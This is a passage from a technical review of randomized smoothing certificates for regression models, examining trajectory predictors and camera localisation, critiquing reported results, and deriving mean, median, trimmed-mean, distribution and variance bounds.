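The certification radius was 0.1 metres for the whole observed path, or about 2.4 centimetres per coordinate if spread evenly. The noise that the method adds is much larger than this radius. σ ranged from 0.08 to 0.4 metres, which gives a typical noise vector a length of 0.34 to 1.7 metres.

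Three of the measures depend on the certified boxes:

- The final bound half-diameter (FBD) is half the diagonal of the last box.
- Certified-FDE is the distance from the true final position to the farthest point of that box.
- Certified-Col is the percentage of test examples in which at least one neighbouring pedestrian is inside the certified boxes.

Bahari and colleagues describe FBD as the distance from the prediction to the farthest point of the box, but their formula gives this distance only if the prediction is at the box's centre. If both intervals run from 0.5 metres below the prediction to 1.5 metres above it, the formula gives 1.4 metres, but the farthest corner is 2.1 metres away.

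### Why the clamped mean gave larger boxes

The paper compares the mean and the median only in plots of prediction error against box size, for the final time step and averaged over all time steps. The mean's boxes were considerably larger for these predictors, but the paper gives no table of values for the mean, so we can't say by what factor.

Bahari and colleagues suggest that trajectory predictors react strongly to input noise and produce diverse outputs, and that outliers affect the mean more than the median. This could explain a less accurate smoothed prediction, but it doesn't explain the size of the boxes, because once the limits l and u are fixed, the mean-smoothing formula uses only the outputs' average, not their spread.

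Suppose the range is −10 to 10 metres and σ = 0.28. One predictor outputs 0 for every noisy copy, and another spreads its outputs evenly over the whole range. Both average 0, so mean smoothing certifies ±2.8 metres for each. Median smoothing certifies an interval of zero width for the first and ±2.8 metres for the second. In this example, median smoothing therefore loses its advantage only when the outputs are spread over the entire range.

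The imposed range probably explains much of the gap. Median smoothing gave EqMotion an FBD of 0.72 metres at σ = 0.28. For a prediction in the middle of its range, mean smoothing can match this only if each coordinate's range is about 3.6 metres wide, but an ordinary walker covers about 6.2 metres in the predicted time. With a range of 20 metres, mean smoothing would give an FBD of about 3.9 metres.

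Outliers in the training predictions can still matter indirectly by widening the range. *Detection as Regression* explains that mean certificates are loose because extreme outputs skew the mean and the bound depends on the global limits.

Bahari and colleagues do not publish their limits or the share of outputs that clamping changed. They also do not say whether they measure the output xy-coordinates from the pedestrian's last observed position. If they use a fixed origin, the limits have to span the places where people walked in the training scenes, a range that may be much wider than the distance one person covers. Repeating the experiment with limits on displacement, or on the deviation from constant velocity, would show how much of the gap comes from this choice.

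Averaging can work well on trajectories without clamping. Schumann and colleagues averaged the outputs of Trajectron++, another trajectory predictor, on recordings of roundabouts. An attack that could shift the observed path by up to 0.25 metres raised the original model's average error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Smoothing with noise of σ = 0.25 metres on the positions reduced the error under the same attack to 1.41 metres, but raised the error without an attack to 0.34 metres. Schumann and colleagues give no certificates for these results and leave it to future work to determine whether existing guarantees are tight enough to be useful for trajectories.

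### Results with the median

The table gives the median-smoothing results for the four predictors. Distances are in metres and collision rates are percentages of test examples.

| Predictor | Original FDE | Smoothed FDE | Certified-FDE | Smoothed collision rate | Certified-Col |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 | 8.0 | 46 |
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 49 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3 | 53 |
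| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6 | 57 |

Smoothing increased EqMotion's error by only 2 centimetres. Its Certified-FDE is almost twice its ordinary error, though part of that difference may come from a loose certificate rather than a weakness in the model.

EqMotion is the most accurate predictor, but D-Pool has the lowest Certified-FDE. Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not necessarily the most robust. The evidence that D-Pool is more robust than EqMotion is weak. D-Pool's error rose by 8 per cent after smoothing and EqMotion's by 2 per cent, but they don't state which σ they used for each. Elsewhere, they report an FBD of 0.78 metres for EqMotion at an FDE of 1.2. If the predictions are near the centres of their boxes, the Certified-FDE at that setting is at most 1.2 + 0.78 = 1.98 metres, slightly below D-Pool's 2.0.

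The two versions of the paper are also inconsistent about D-Pool. According to the 2025 text, D-Pool has smaller boxes than EqMotion at any given FDE below 1.25. In the 2024 preprint, Bahari and colleagues reported an FBD of 1.1 metres for D-Pool at an FDE of 1.21, compared with 0.77 for EqMotion.

Attacks might cause predicted collisions in fewer than half of all scenes, despite the high values of Certified-Col. A square box with an FBD of 0.93 metres has sides of 1.3 metres, so in a crowd a neighbour will often be inside one of the 12 boxes. But the attacker may be unable to move the prediction to the neighbour's position, and is even less likely to be able to reach the worst point of every box at once.

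### What the denoiser contributed

Bahari and colleagues first tested the denoiser without a predictor. It reduced noise of 0.24 to 0.14 and noise of 0.40 to 0.24. A Wiener filter, a classical statistical method for removing noise, reduced the same noise levels to 0.16 and 0.26. The denoiser also made the certified boxes smaller at the same accuracy, as the FBD values for smoothed EqMotion show.

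| FDE (m) | FBD without denoiser (m) | FBD with denoiser (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Adding the denoiser lowers the FDE from 1.4 metres to 1.2 metres and the FBD from 0.80 to slightly less.

It is unclear how much of this gain requires a diffusion model. The 2024 preprint used a Wiener filter as the denoiser, yet its FBD values, both with and without denoising, are exactly the same as the later version's. The main results for D-Pool, AutoBot and EqMotion are also identical in both versions. The paper doesn't explain the match. The two denoisers may perform equally well to two decimal places, or the later version may have kept some of the old numbers.

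A denoiser should help the median more than it helps the clamped mean. At a given σ, it makes the noisy outputs scatter less, which narrows the median's certified interval. The clamped mean's interval does not depend on the scatter, so it improves only if the denoiser shifts the average, narrows the recorded range or lets the user choose a larger σ without losing accuracy.

Bahari and colleagues also used the denoiser in a simulated robot that had to cross a crowd. Noise of size 0.2 in the robot's observations raised its collision rate from 13.1 to 21.0 per cent, and the denoiser reduced it to 15.1 per cent. This improvement came from cleaner inputs and did not involve a certificate.

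### Several predicted paths

Many predictors output several possible paths, called modes, because a pedestrian at a corner might turn or go straight. Bahari and colleagues tested a version of EqMotion with 20 modes. They treated its output as one list of 20 × 24 = 480 numbers and certified each number separately.

Taking each mode's median across the noisy copies assumes that the mode always represents the same kind of behaviour. If mode 7 predicts a left turn for one noisy copy and a right turn for the next, its median mixes the two. The certificate is still valid, but the box may be large.

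| Model | FDE (m) | FBD (m) | Certified-FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 1.13 | 0.99 | 2.07 |
| 20 modes | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.38 |

Bahari and colleagues calculate the results for 20 modes, which look much better, using only the mode with the lowest Certified-FDE. Finding that mode requires the pedestrian's true final position, which isn't available when the car makes its prediction, so the car can't identify which of its 20 certified paths the 1.38 metres refers to. Planning around all of them would mean avoiding 20 boxes at each time step. The car could instead use the mode with the highest predicted probability, but the Certified-FDE would then be the same as the best mode's or higher.

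The three numbers for 20 modes are also hard to reconcile. If the predictions were at the centres of their boxes, Certified-FDE could be at most 0.39 + 0.64 = 1.03 metres on average. For it to reach the reported 1.38, the farthest corner would have to be about 0.99 metres from the prediction on average, which would put the predictions far off centre. Alternatively, the FDE may come from a different mode, the one closest to the true position. The preprint reported the same 0.39 under a different selection rule.

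That older rule depended even more heavily on the true path. For each noisy copy, it kept only the prediction closest to the true path and then smoothed those predictions, so the smoothed predictor could not be used on a street, where the true path isn't known in advance. *TrajRS* describes the method of Bahari and colleagues as certifying only the single best mode, which matches the preprint. The 2025 version certifies all the modes but reports results for one.

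### Noise on other pedestrians

The main experiments add noise to one pedestrian's path and treat the neighbours' observed positions as exact. When Bahari and colleagues added noise to everyone's path, EqMotion's FBD rose from 0.99 to 1.21 metres, while its FDE stayed at 1.13. They attribute the increase to the predictor making each path depend on the others.

The paper doesn't say how the radius of 0.1 metres applies in this setting. In the formula, the radius limits the combined change to all observed paths, so allowing an error of 0.1 metres for each of ten pedestrians would require a radius of √10 × 0.1, or about 0.32 metres, and therefore larger boxes.

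### Attacks and tracking errors

The gradient attack raised the original EqMotion's FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 metres on a subset of the data. On the same subset, Bahari and colleagues report a Certified-FDE of 1.87 metres for smoothed EqMotion. They present this figure as being in the same range as the 1.73 metres, but guaranteed.

The attack gives a lower bound on the original model's worst-case error, while the certificate, if it holds, gives an upper bound on the smoothed model's. The comparison therefore does not show which model is more robust, and the paper gives no average error for the smoothed model under attack. Both figures are averages over many pedestrians, so the certified error exceeds 1.87 metres for some of them.

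In one example, an attack moved the original model's prediction by more than 2 metres, compared with a maximum of 1.8 metres for the step-repeating predictor. When Bahari and colleagues attacked the smoothed model in the same example, its prediction stayed inside its certified box.

They also tested observed paths that an automatic detection and tracking system had extracted from self-driving car recordings. The smoothed predictions for the tracked and accurate paths both fell inside the certified box. This is encouraging, but they do not report how large the tracking errors were. The certificate covers only errors of up to 0.1 metres over the whole path, which a tracker could easily exceed.

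### The guarantee as implemented

Neither the 2025 algorithm nor the one in the preprint includes a margin for sampling error, and the preprint's code has no setting for a failure probability. With 100 noisy copies, each limit of a median-smoothing box has a roughly even chance of being tighter than the true quantile, and most boxes will have at least one limit that is too tight.

These boxes may still contain every output an attacker could cause, because the formula allows for a worst-case base model and a real predictor is usually less sensitive, but the calculation no longer proves this. The published FBD and Certified-FDE values are estimates of what the method could guarantee with unlimited samples.

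The binomial method described earlier gives safe limits. The table shows its effect with 100 copies and a failure probability of 2.5 per cent for each limit. The last column applies if the noisy outputs are roughly normally distributed.

| σ (m) | R/σ | Upper limit without correction | Upper limit with correction | Increase in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.25 | about the 90th smallest output | 96th | 1.4 times |
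| 0.28 | 0.36 | about the 64th | 74th | 1.8 times |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | about the 60th | 70th | 2.1 times |

At σ = 0.28, the correction would raise EqMotion's FBD from 0.72 to about 1.3 metres. The increase is greatest at high noise levels, where the published boxes are smallest, so raising σ shrinks the boxes less than it does in the published curves.

Widening the box by the factors in the table would also change the comparison with the attack. If smoothed EqMotion has an ordinary error of about 1.14 metres on the attacked subset, the certified box adds about 0.73 metres, giving a Certified-FDE of 1.87 metres. The wider box would raise that to between 2.2 and 2.7 metres.

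The correction probably wouldn't reverse the ranking of mean and median. With a range of 20 metres, σ = 0.28 and a prediction in the middle, Hoeffding's margin makes the mean-smoothing interval about 1.9 times as wide, from ±2.8 to ±5.2 metres. The median's interval widens by a similar factor.

Using more noisy copies would fix most of the problem. *TrajRS* used 10,000 copies for its main experiments, with a binomial confidence bound and a failure probability of 0.001. With that many copies, the correction at σ = 0.28 and 2.5 per cent per limit would widen EqMotion's median intervals by only about 7 per cent. But each forecast would then need 100 times as many runs of the denoiser and the predictor.

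## What changes if outputs need only stay acceptable with high probability?

If a model's output only has to be acceptable with high probability, one can certify a single noisy run even if its outputs have no bounded range. Each output counts as either acceptable or not, so it doesn't matter how extreme the unacceptable ones are. Averaging several runs makes a bounded range necessary again, because one extreme output can make the average unacceptable. Trimming the extremes before averaging removes the need for a bounded range.

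### A certificate for one noisy run

*RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) lets the user choose an acceptance region and a probability P. The acceptance region is the set of outputs the user considers accurate enough, for example every value within 1 metre of f(x), the base model's prediction for the unaltered input. The model adds fresh Gaussian noise e to each input and runs once. The certificate guarantees that for every input change δ of size at most R, the output f(x + δ + e) is acceptable with probability at least P.

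The radius follows from the argument already used for the median. Let p be the share of noisy outputs at x that are acceptable. An input change of size R can lower this share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) at worst. Setting this equal to P and solving for R gives

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

Suppose 95 per cent of the noisy outputs are acceptable and σ = 0.2. With P = 0.8, the certified radius is 0.16 metres. It falls to 0.07 metres with P = 0.9 and to zero with P = 0.95, because any reduction in the share by the attacker would then take it below P. Certifying the usual radius of 0.1 metres with P = 0.8 requires at least 91 per cent of the noisy outputs at x to be acceptable.

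This certificate covers the base model f with noise added to its input, although Rekavandi and colleagues call it a certificate for the base model. It gives no guarantee for f on the plain input.

The user estimates p by counting acceptable outputs. If 95 of 100 noisy outputs are acceptable, the user can be 97.5 per cent confident that p is at least 0.887. Using this lower bound instead of the observed 0.95 reduces the radius at P = 0.8 from 0.16 to 0.07 metres. If 9,500 of 10,000 outputs are acceptable, the radius is 0.15 metres.

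P is separate from the failure probability β, the chance that the certificate is wrong. Even when the certificate is right, a share 1 − P of the outputs may be unacceptable, and nothing limits how bad they are. At P = 0.8, a car that makes ten predictions per second could make two unacceptable ones every second.

For a model with several outputs, the definition requires each output to be acceptable with probability P, but it doesn't require all of them to be acceptable at once with that probability. If five coordinates each fail on a different fifth of the noise draws, each is acceptable 80 per cent of the time, yet every prediction contains an unacceptable coordinate. The user can avoid this by counting a path as acceptable only if all 24 of its coordinates are, and letting p be the share of acceptable paths. The formula for the radius stays the same.

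### Averaging brings the range back

A single noisy run gives an erratic prediction, so a user would normally prefer to average several. Suppose 99 of 100 noisy outputs are 0 metres and the other is 150 metres. The average is 1.5 metres, which is outside an acceptance region of ±1 metre even though 99 per cent of the outputs are acceptable.

Statisticians measure this sensitivity with the breakdown point, the smallest share of a sample that can move a summary arbitrarily far by taking extreme values. A single output can do this to an average, however large the sample, so the average has a breakdown point of zero. The median has a breakdown point of one half.

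More samples don't solve the problem. The average of many outputs is close to their true mean, so if the mean at x + δ is inside the acceptance region, the average almost certainly is too. But the user doesn't know the mean at x + δ. As Rekavandi and colleagues point out, this result therefore gives no limit on δ. They get one by making three assumptions:

- Every output lies between l and u.
- The number of noisy copies n is large.
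- At every input within the radius, the acceptable outputs have an average within τ of f(x).

Let b be the upper edge of the acceptance region. In the worst case, all acceptable outputs lie at f(x) + τ and all others at u. The average then stays at or below b as long as the share of unacceptable outputs is at most

s = (b − f(x) − τ)/(u − f(x) − τ).

The lower edge gives a second value of s, and the smaller of the two counts. If a share q of the outputs is acceptable after the input change, the average is acceptable with probability at least

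P(Bin(n, 1 − q) ≤ ns) = I_q(n − ns, ns + 1).

The left side is the chance that at most ns of the n outputs are unacceptable. I_q is the regularized incomplete beta function, which gives the same binomial sum in a single expression.

For example, take f(x) = 0, an acceptance region of ±1 metre, a range of ±10 metres and τ = 0. Then s = 0.1, because if 10 per cent of the outputs lie at 10 metres and the rest average 0, the mean moves by exactly 1 metre. With many noisy copies, the average is almost certain to be acceptable if fewer than 10 per cent of the outputs are unacceptable, but there is no such guarantee if more are. The radius is therefore close to σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − s)), whatever P the user chose.

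The table applies this to the earlier example with p = 0.95 and σ = 0.2. A single noisy run has a radius of 0.16 metres at P = 0.8 in every row.

| Output range (m) | Unacceptable share the average tolerates | Radius for the average (m) |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 50% | 0.33 |
| ±4 | 25% | 0.19 |
| ±5 | 20% | 0.16 |
| ±10 | 10% | 0.07 |
| ±20 | 5% | 0 |
| ±50 | 2% | none |

A single run may be unacceptable 20 per cent of the time, so averaging improves the radius only if the average stays acceptable when more than 20 per cent of the outputs are unacceptable. In this example, that requires an output range narrower than ±5 metres, five times the acceptance region. With a wider range, the averaged model has a smaller certified radius than the unaveraged one.

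The assumption about τ is harder to justify than the range. An input change that moves every output from 0 to 0.9 metres leaves all of them acceptable but moves their average by 0.9 metres. Allowing for this with τ = 0.9 reduces s from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. The user can't check τ by sampling at x, because the assumption must also hold at every other input within the radius. Rekavandi and colleagues argue only that the assumption is plausible when the acceptance region is narrow and symmetric.

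They also offer a version without τ, the discounted certificate, which lets the average leave the acceptance region by a chosen multiple of the region's half-width. With a multiple of 2, single outputs must still be within 1 metre to count as acceptable, but the average may be up to 3 metres away. In the worst case, all acceptable outputs lie at 1 metre and the others at 10, so the average stays within 3 metres if at most 2/9, or 22 per cent, of outputs are unacceptable. The radius is 0.18 metres, slightly more than the 0.16 metres for a single run, but the tolerance is three times as wide. A single run judged by the wider tolerance would also do better, and if the noisy outputs were normally distributed, practically all of them would be within 3 metres.

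The formulas in the 2024 preprint contain two errors. A sign error makes the rule for choosing between the two edges always select the upper one. The formulas also round ns up when they should round it down. With ten noisy copies and s = 2/9, rounding up allows three unacceptable outputs, but three outputs at 10 metres and seven at 1 metre average 3.7 metres, which is outside the tolerance. The rounding hardly matters when n is large. Rekavandi and colleagues published the paper in a journal in 2025.

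### What a loose range did in practice

The first experiment in *RS-Reg* used the function 10 sin(2x₁) + (x₂ − 2)² + 15 at 25 grid points. The acceptance region was ±6, the range 0 to 35, P = 0.8, σ = 0.23 and n = 10,000, with τ set to 0. Averaging gave only slightly larger radii than a single run because, by the formula, the average tolerates between 21 and 32 per cent of unacceptable outputs at these points, just above the 20 per cent at which averaging begins to help. The discounted certificate gave larger radii still. When Rekavandi and colleagues tested input changes within the certified radii, the share of acceptable predictions stayed above 80 per cent at every point, often far above, so the bound was loose.

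In the second experiment, Rekavandi and colleagues tested DSAC*, an existing camera localisation system, which estimates from a photograph where the camera stood. They used 120 photographs of the Great Court scene from Cambridge Landmarks, a collection of outdoor photographs with known camera positions. They set the acceptance region to ±5 metres and the range to −15 to 85 metres.

In a range of 100 metres, every prediction is at least 50 metres from one end. The average therefore tolerates at most 10 per cent unacceptable outputs, and without a discount its certified radius is always smaller than that of a single run at P = 0.8. Rekavandi and colleagues used a discount with a multiple of 2, which widens the tolerance to 15 metres. Even then, the tolerated share of unacceptable outputs exceeds 20 per cent only for predictions within about 5 metres of the middle of the range. Averaging lowered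 the localisation error but gave smaller certified radii than a single run. They attribute the smaller radii mainly to the wide range.

The results are reported as a certified median error. For each photograph, this takes the measured error after an input change of size r and adds 1.5 metres if r exceeds the certified radius. The median is then taken over all photographs. This is useful for comparing methods, but it isn't an upper limit on the error, because the certificate allows the average to move by 15 metres, while the penalty for having no certificate is only 1.5 metres.

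### Trimming before averaging

A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the outputs at each end before averaging the rest. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) uses it to avoid relying on either the output range or the assumption about τ. The method, called α-smoothing, applies the trimmed mean to each output coordinate.

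1. Run the model on n noisy copies of the input and sort the outputs.
2. Discard the k smallest and the k largest, where k is αn rounded to the nearest whole number and α is the trimming fraction.
3. Average the rest.

With α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median.

Suppose the acceptance region is an interval and at most k outputs are unacceptable. Even if all of them are at the same end, trimming removes every one. The remaining outputs are acceptable, and so is their average, because an average of numbers in an interval stays in it. If more than k outputs are unacceptable, the proof assumes that the prediction fails. The trimmed mean is therefore acceptable with probability at least

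P(Bin(n, 1 − q) ≤ k) = I_q(n − k, k + 1),

where q is again the acceptable share after the input change. This is the formula for bounded averages with the number of trimmed outputs in place of ns. Trimming 10 per cent at each end gives the same protection as a range of ±10 metres gave the average in the table, without assuming any range.

With q = 0.9 and n = 50, the guarantee depends strongly on α.

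| α | Outputs trimmed at each end | Guaranteed probability of an acceptable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.14 | 7 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 8 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.99 |

Without trimming or a range, all 50 outputs have to be acceptable, which has a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. At least eight outputs have to be trimmed to improve on the 90 per cent of a single run. Rekavandi and colleagues state that any α of at least 0.136 is enough, but the row for 0.14 shows that this isn't quite right. Their calculation puts the break-even point at 7.3 trimmed outputs, and the number has to be whole.

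Let q* be the smallest q at which the guaranteed probability reaches P. The radius is then σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q*)). In the running example, with p = 0.95, σ = 0.2, P = 0.8 and 50 noisy copies, trimming with α = 0.35 gives a radius of 0.23 metres, compared with 0.16 for a single run and 0.14 for trimming with α = 0.2. With P = 0.8, α must exceed 0.2 for trimming to help, just as the bounded average had to tolerate more than 20 per cent.

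These radii are measured in Euclidean norm. To get a single limit on how much each input number may change, Rekavandi and colleagues divide the radius by the square root of the number of inputs. For a pedestrian's 18 observed coordinates, a radius of 0.23 metres becomes a limit of about 5 centimetres per coordinate.

The guarantee applies to the trimmed mean of the n outputs the system computes. Mean and median smoothing instead certify the exact mean or median over all possible noise, so the deployed estimate needs an extra margin. With the trimmed mean, P already includes the randomness of the prediction, and the only further chance of failure, β, comes from estimating p.

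The proof cautiously assumes that trimming removes only k unacceptable outputs, because an attacker might push them all to the same end. Trimming can remove up to 2k if they are split evenly between the two ends.

### Results on Cambridge Landmarks

Rekavandi and colleagues first tested the unbounded function 10 sin(2x₁) + 2(x₂ − 2)³ at 25 grid points, with P = 0.8, σ = 0.15, an acceptance region of ±6 and n = 10,000. Trimming changes only the term Φ⁻¹(q*), so it adds the same amount to the radius at every point, about 0.07 for α = 0.35 and 0.12 for α = 0.49. When they randomly changed inputs within the certified radii, trimmed predictions were almost always acceptable, while single runs varied widely. This is only a mild test, because random changes are much weaker than a deliberate attack.

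They then applied the method to DSAC* on three of the largest scenes in Cambridge Landmarks.

| Scene | Photographs | Acceptance region (m) | P | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Court | 760 | ±5 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| King's College | 343 | ±1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| St. Mary Church | 530 | ±5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In all three scenes, trimming gave a lower certified median error than a single run at every tested size of input change. On Great Court, the result was almost the same as the earlier one for discounted averages, but the predictions had to stay within 5 metres instead of 15. The paper shows the errors as curves and gives no table of values.

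The certified radii are small. Rekavandi and colleagues estimated p from 100 noisy copies at 75 per cent confidence, so even if all 100 outputs are acceptable, the lower limit for p is only 0.986. On Great Court, this limits the certified radius to about 0.09 with trimming and 0.07 for a single run. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.09 spread evenly over the roughly 410,000 pixels of a photograph alters each by little more than one part in 10,000. At 75 per cent confidence, up to a quarter of the certificates could also be wrong on average.

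Some photographs had a negative radius, meaning the noisy outputs were not acceptable often enough even without an attack. Many of these photographs had poor lighting or an obstructed view. Every prediction off the camera's route had a negative radius, which suggests the method can flag some of the model's mistakes.

These experiments are closer to a test of the median than of a partly trimmed average. They used α = 0.35 and only ten noisy copies per prediction, so the paper's rounding rule removes the four lowest and four highest outputs. The average of the remaining two is the median. The random-change check on the synthetic function used five noisy copies, so the same rule left only the middle output.

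A separate comparison on 50 Great Court photographs varied α between 0.15 and 0.45. Smaller values gave a slightly lower median error when the input change was small, because the average included more outputs. Larger values gave larger certified radii and a lower mean error throughout, so there was little reason to trim less for the camera task.

### More than one acceptable outcome

The proof for trimming requires an acceptance region without gaps. At the fork in the earlier example, a user might accept a predicted position near either path. All the noisy outputs could then be acceptable while their trimmed mean lies in the gap between the paths. A certificate for a single noisy run avoids this problem because it involves no averaging.

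*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* handles this case by trimming within each output region separately, so it never averages a left turn with a right turn. Its bound uses the probability that at most a share α of the outputs in a region lie outside that region's acceptable box.

### Where to centre the acceptance region

Zhang and Frank object that both methods check whether the smoothed prediction stays near the base model's output, although the user deploys the smoothed prediction. They also write that *RS-Reg* centres its region on the true value, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction.

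The papers mostly support the first description. Both definitions measure distance from a value y. *RS-Reg* sets y = f(x) in its notation, although it also uses y for the true value when discussing training. The paper on α-smoothing explicitly places the region around f(x). A user can compute f(x) with one extra run of the model, so the certificate is available at prediction time.

Centring the acceptable range on f(x) can rule out a certificate even when the smoothed prediction is stable. Suppose f(x) is 0 but all noisy outputs are close to 2 metres, before and after any small input change. The smoothed prediction barely changes, but no output falls within 1 metre of f(x), so there is no certificate. The method can therefore fail because smoothing has corrected an unusual value of the base model, although such corrections are one reason to smooth.

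When a certificate exists, it still limits how far the deployed prediction can move. Suppose the acceptance region is ±1 metre around f(x), and the smoothed prediction at x is 0.4 metres from f(x). After any input change within the radius, the new smoothed prediction is within 1 metre of f(x) with probability at least P, and therefore within 1.4 metres of the original smoothed prediction. The objection is therefore more about certificates being loose or missing than about their being invalid.

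Zhang and Frank add that centring the region on the smoothed prediction would invalidate the guarantee, because the centre would then be random. This is true if the user computes the centre from the same noisy copies used to count the acceptable outputs. Those outputs tend to lie closer to their own average than fresh outputs would, so the count would be too high.

The user can avoid this by computing the smoothed prediction from one batch of noisy copies, fixing the acceptance region around it, and estimating p from a second batch. Given the first batch, the centre is a fixed number, and the certificate allows any fixed region. Kumar and Goldstein already use separate samples this way for center smoothing. For α-smoothing, the guarantee would then be that a new prediction at any input within the radius has probability at least P of being acceptably close to the prediction the user has already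 received.

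## Can more information about the outputs make a loose range harmless?

A loose range does little harm if the user knows more than the average of the noisy outputs, such as their variance or whole distribution. In practice the user has to estimate these from samples, and the allowance for sampling error depends on the range. With 10,000 noisy copies, a loose range weakens the certificate only slightly, but with 100 it is still the main influence on the certificate.

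The extra information requires no more runs of the model, because the noisy copies used to compute the average also show how the outputs are distributed. The examples again use R/σ = 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

### The whole distribution

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that scores 0.55 on every noisy copy of an image. Changing the input cannot alter its average score, yet a certificate that uses only the average has to allow for a model that scores 1 on 55 per cent of the copies and 0 on the rest. The same happens in regression. If every noisy output is 4 metres and the range is −10 to 10 metres, the mean-smoothing certificate runs from 0.2 to 6.9 metres, although the smoothed prediction cannot change.

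To use the whole distribution, let T(s) be the share of noisy outputs at x that are at least s. The average output is then

g(x) = l + ∫ T(s) ds,

where the integral runs over all thresholds s from l to u. The upper limit follows in two steps.

1. For a fixed s, an input change of size R can raise the share T(s) to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(T(s)) + R/σ), by the same argument as for the median.
2. Putting this limit in place of T(s) at every threshold gives g(x + δ) ≤ l + ∫ Φ(Φ⁻¹(T(s)) + R/σ) ds.

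Replacing R/σ with −R/σ gives the lower limit. All the shares can reach their limits at once, because the worst cases at the different thresholds are nested half-spaces facing the same direction. The worst model is therefore a step function that increases in the direction of the input change, so nobody can prove a tighter interval from the distribution alone.

If the user knows T exactly, the certified interval no longer depends on the range. Thresholds above every possible output have a share of 0, which stays 0 after the input change, so they add nothing to the integral. In the earlier example with 99 per cent of the outputs at 4 metres and 1 per cent at 40, the certified interval runs from 4.1 to 5.2 metres without any clamping. For normally distributed outputs, the most the average can move is exactly R/σ standard deviations. For the step-repeating predictor, this equals 1.77 metres,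 which is the true maximum.

### What the unseen tail costs

A sample can't show that T(s) is exactly 0. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, a result from 1956 about how far a sample's distribution can be from the true one. With probability at least 1 − β, the observed share is within

√(ln(2/β)/(2n))

of the true share at every threshold simultaneously. With 10,000 noisy copies and β = 0.001, this is 1.9 percentage points. Even if no sampled output exceeds 1 metre, the user has to assume that 1.9 per cent of all outputs might lie at the top of the range. An input change can raise that share to 5.9 per cent, so every 10 metres of range above the largest sampled output add about 0.6 metres to the upper limit.

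| Noisy copies | Possible unseen share | Cost of 10 unused metres (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.5% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.9% | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 0.2 |

For comparison, a certificate based on the mean alone loosens by about 3.8 metres for every 10 metres between the prediction and the limits, even if the user knows the mean exactly. With 100 copies, the extra information therefore barely improves the certificate.

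The inequality is wasteful in the tail because it allows the same error at every threshold. A separate limit for the share of outputs above the largest sampled one would be much tighter. If that share were more than 0.07 per cent, all 10,000 outputs would miss it with a probability of less than 0.001. Using this limit for the unused part of the range reduces the cost of 10 metres from 0.6 metres to about 4 centimetres. (This refinement is a derivation from the binomial argument used for the median, and Kumar and colleagues don't include it.)

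In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over a finite list of thresholds, and their placement matters when the range is loose. Kumar and colleagues space them so that equally many sampled outputs fall between each neighbouring pair. With ten thresholds, the top tenth of the outputs lies above the last one, and the formula treats all of these outputs as if they could lie at u. Every 10 metres of unused range then loosens the certified bound by 2.5 metres instead of 0.6. Adding a threshold at the largest sampled output avoids this.

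In their own experiments, they certified the scores of image classifiers, which lie between 0 and 1, so the range was not loose. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, the distribution-based certificate clearly beat the one based on the mean. On small colour images, it still won most comparisons when they unfairly favoured the mean-based certificate by leaving out its sampling margin.

### A certificate from the variance

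Zhang and Frank replace the range with the variance C of the noisy outputs at x. Their certificate is

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √(C · (exp(R²/σ²) − 1)).

They derive it with the calculus of variations, which finds the function that maximises a quantity under given constraints. A shorter derivation starts with r, the factor by which the input change multiplies the probability density of the noisy copies.

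1. The change in the average equals the average of (f − g(x))·(r − 1) over the noisy copies of x.
2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of f times the standard deviation of r.
3. For Gaussian noise, the variance of r is exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1, which is largest at ‖δ‖ = R.

With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and R/σ = 0.5, the smoothed prediction can move by at most 0.27 metres. This bound does not depend on the output range, and the user needs the variance only at x, not at the other inputs within the radius.

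The table compares the certified intervals when the user knows the statistics exactly. The column for the mean assumes outputs clamped to between −10 and 10 metres.

| Noisy outputs | Mean and range (m) | Variance (m) | Whole distribution (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 4 m | 0.2 to 6.9 | 4 | 4 |
| 99% at 4 m, 1% at 40 m | 0.3 to 7.0 | 2.4 to 6.3 | 4.1 to 5.2 |
| Normal around 0, standard deviation 3.54 m | −3.8 to 3.8 | −1.9 to 1.9 | −1.8 to 1.8 |
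| Half at −10 m, half at 10 m | −3.8 to 3.8 | −5.3 to 5.3 | −3.8 to 3.8 |

The last row shows that the variance can give a wider interval than the range. The worst function for the variance certificate is proportional to r − 1, which grows exponentially in the direction of the input change. The certificate must allow for this growth even if the outputs cannot exceed 10 metres. With the mean in the middle of this range, the variance gives the tighter interval only if the standard deviation is below about 7.2 metres.

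The exponential growth also makes the certificate loosen quickly at large radii. Its bound on the shift is 0.53 standard deviations at R/σ = 0.5, 1.3 at R/σ = 1, and 7.3 at R/σ = 2. For normally distributed outputs, the largest possible shift at R/σ = 2 is 2 standard deviations. Some models, such as the one that divides a distance by a noisy speed, have no finite variance under noise, but they can still be certified using the median.

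### Adding the gradient

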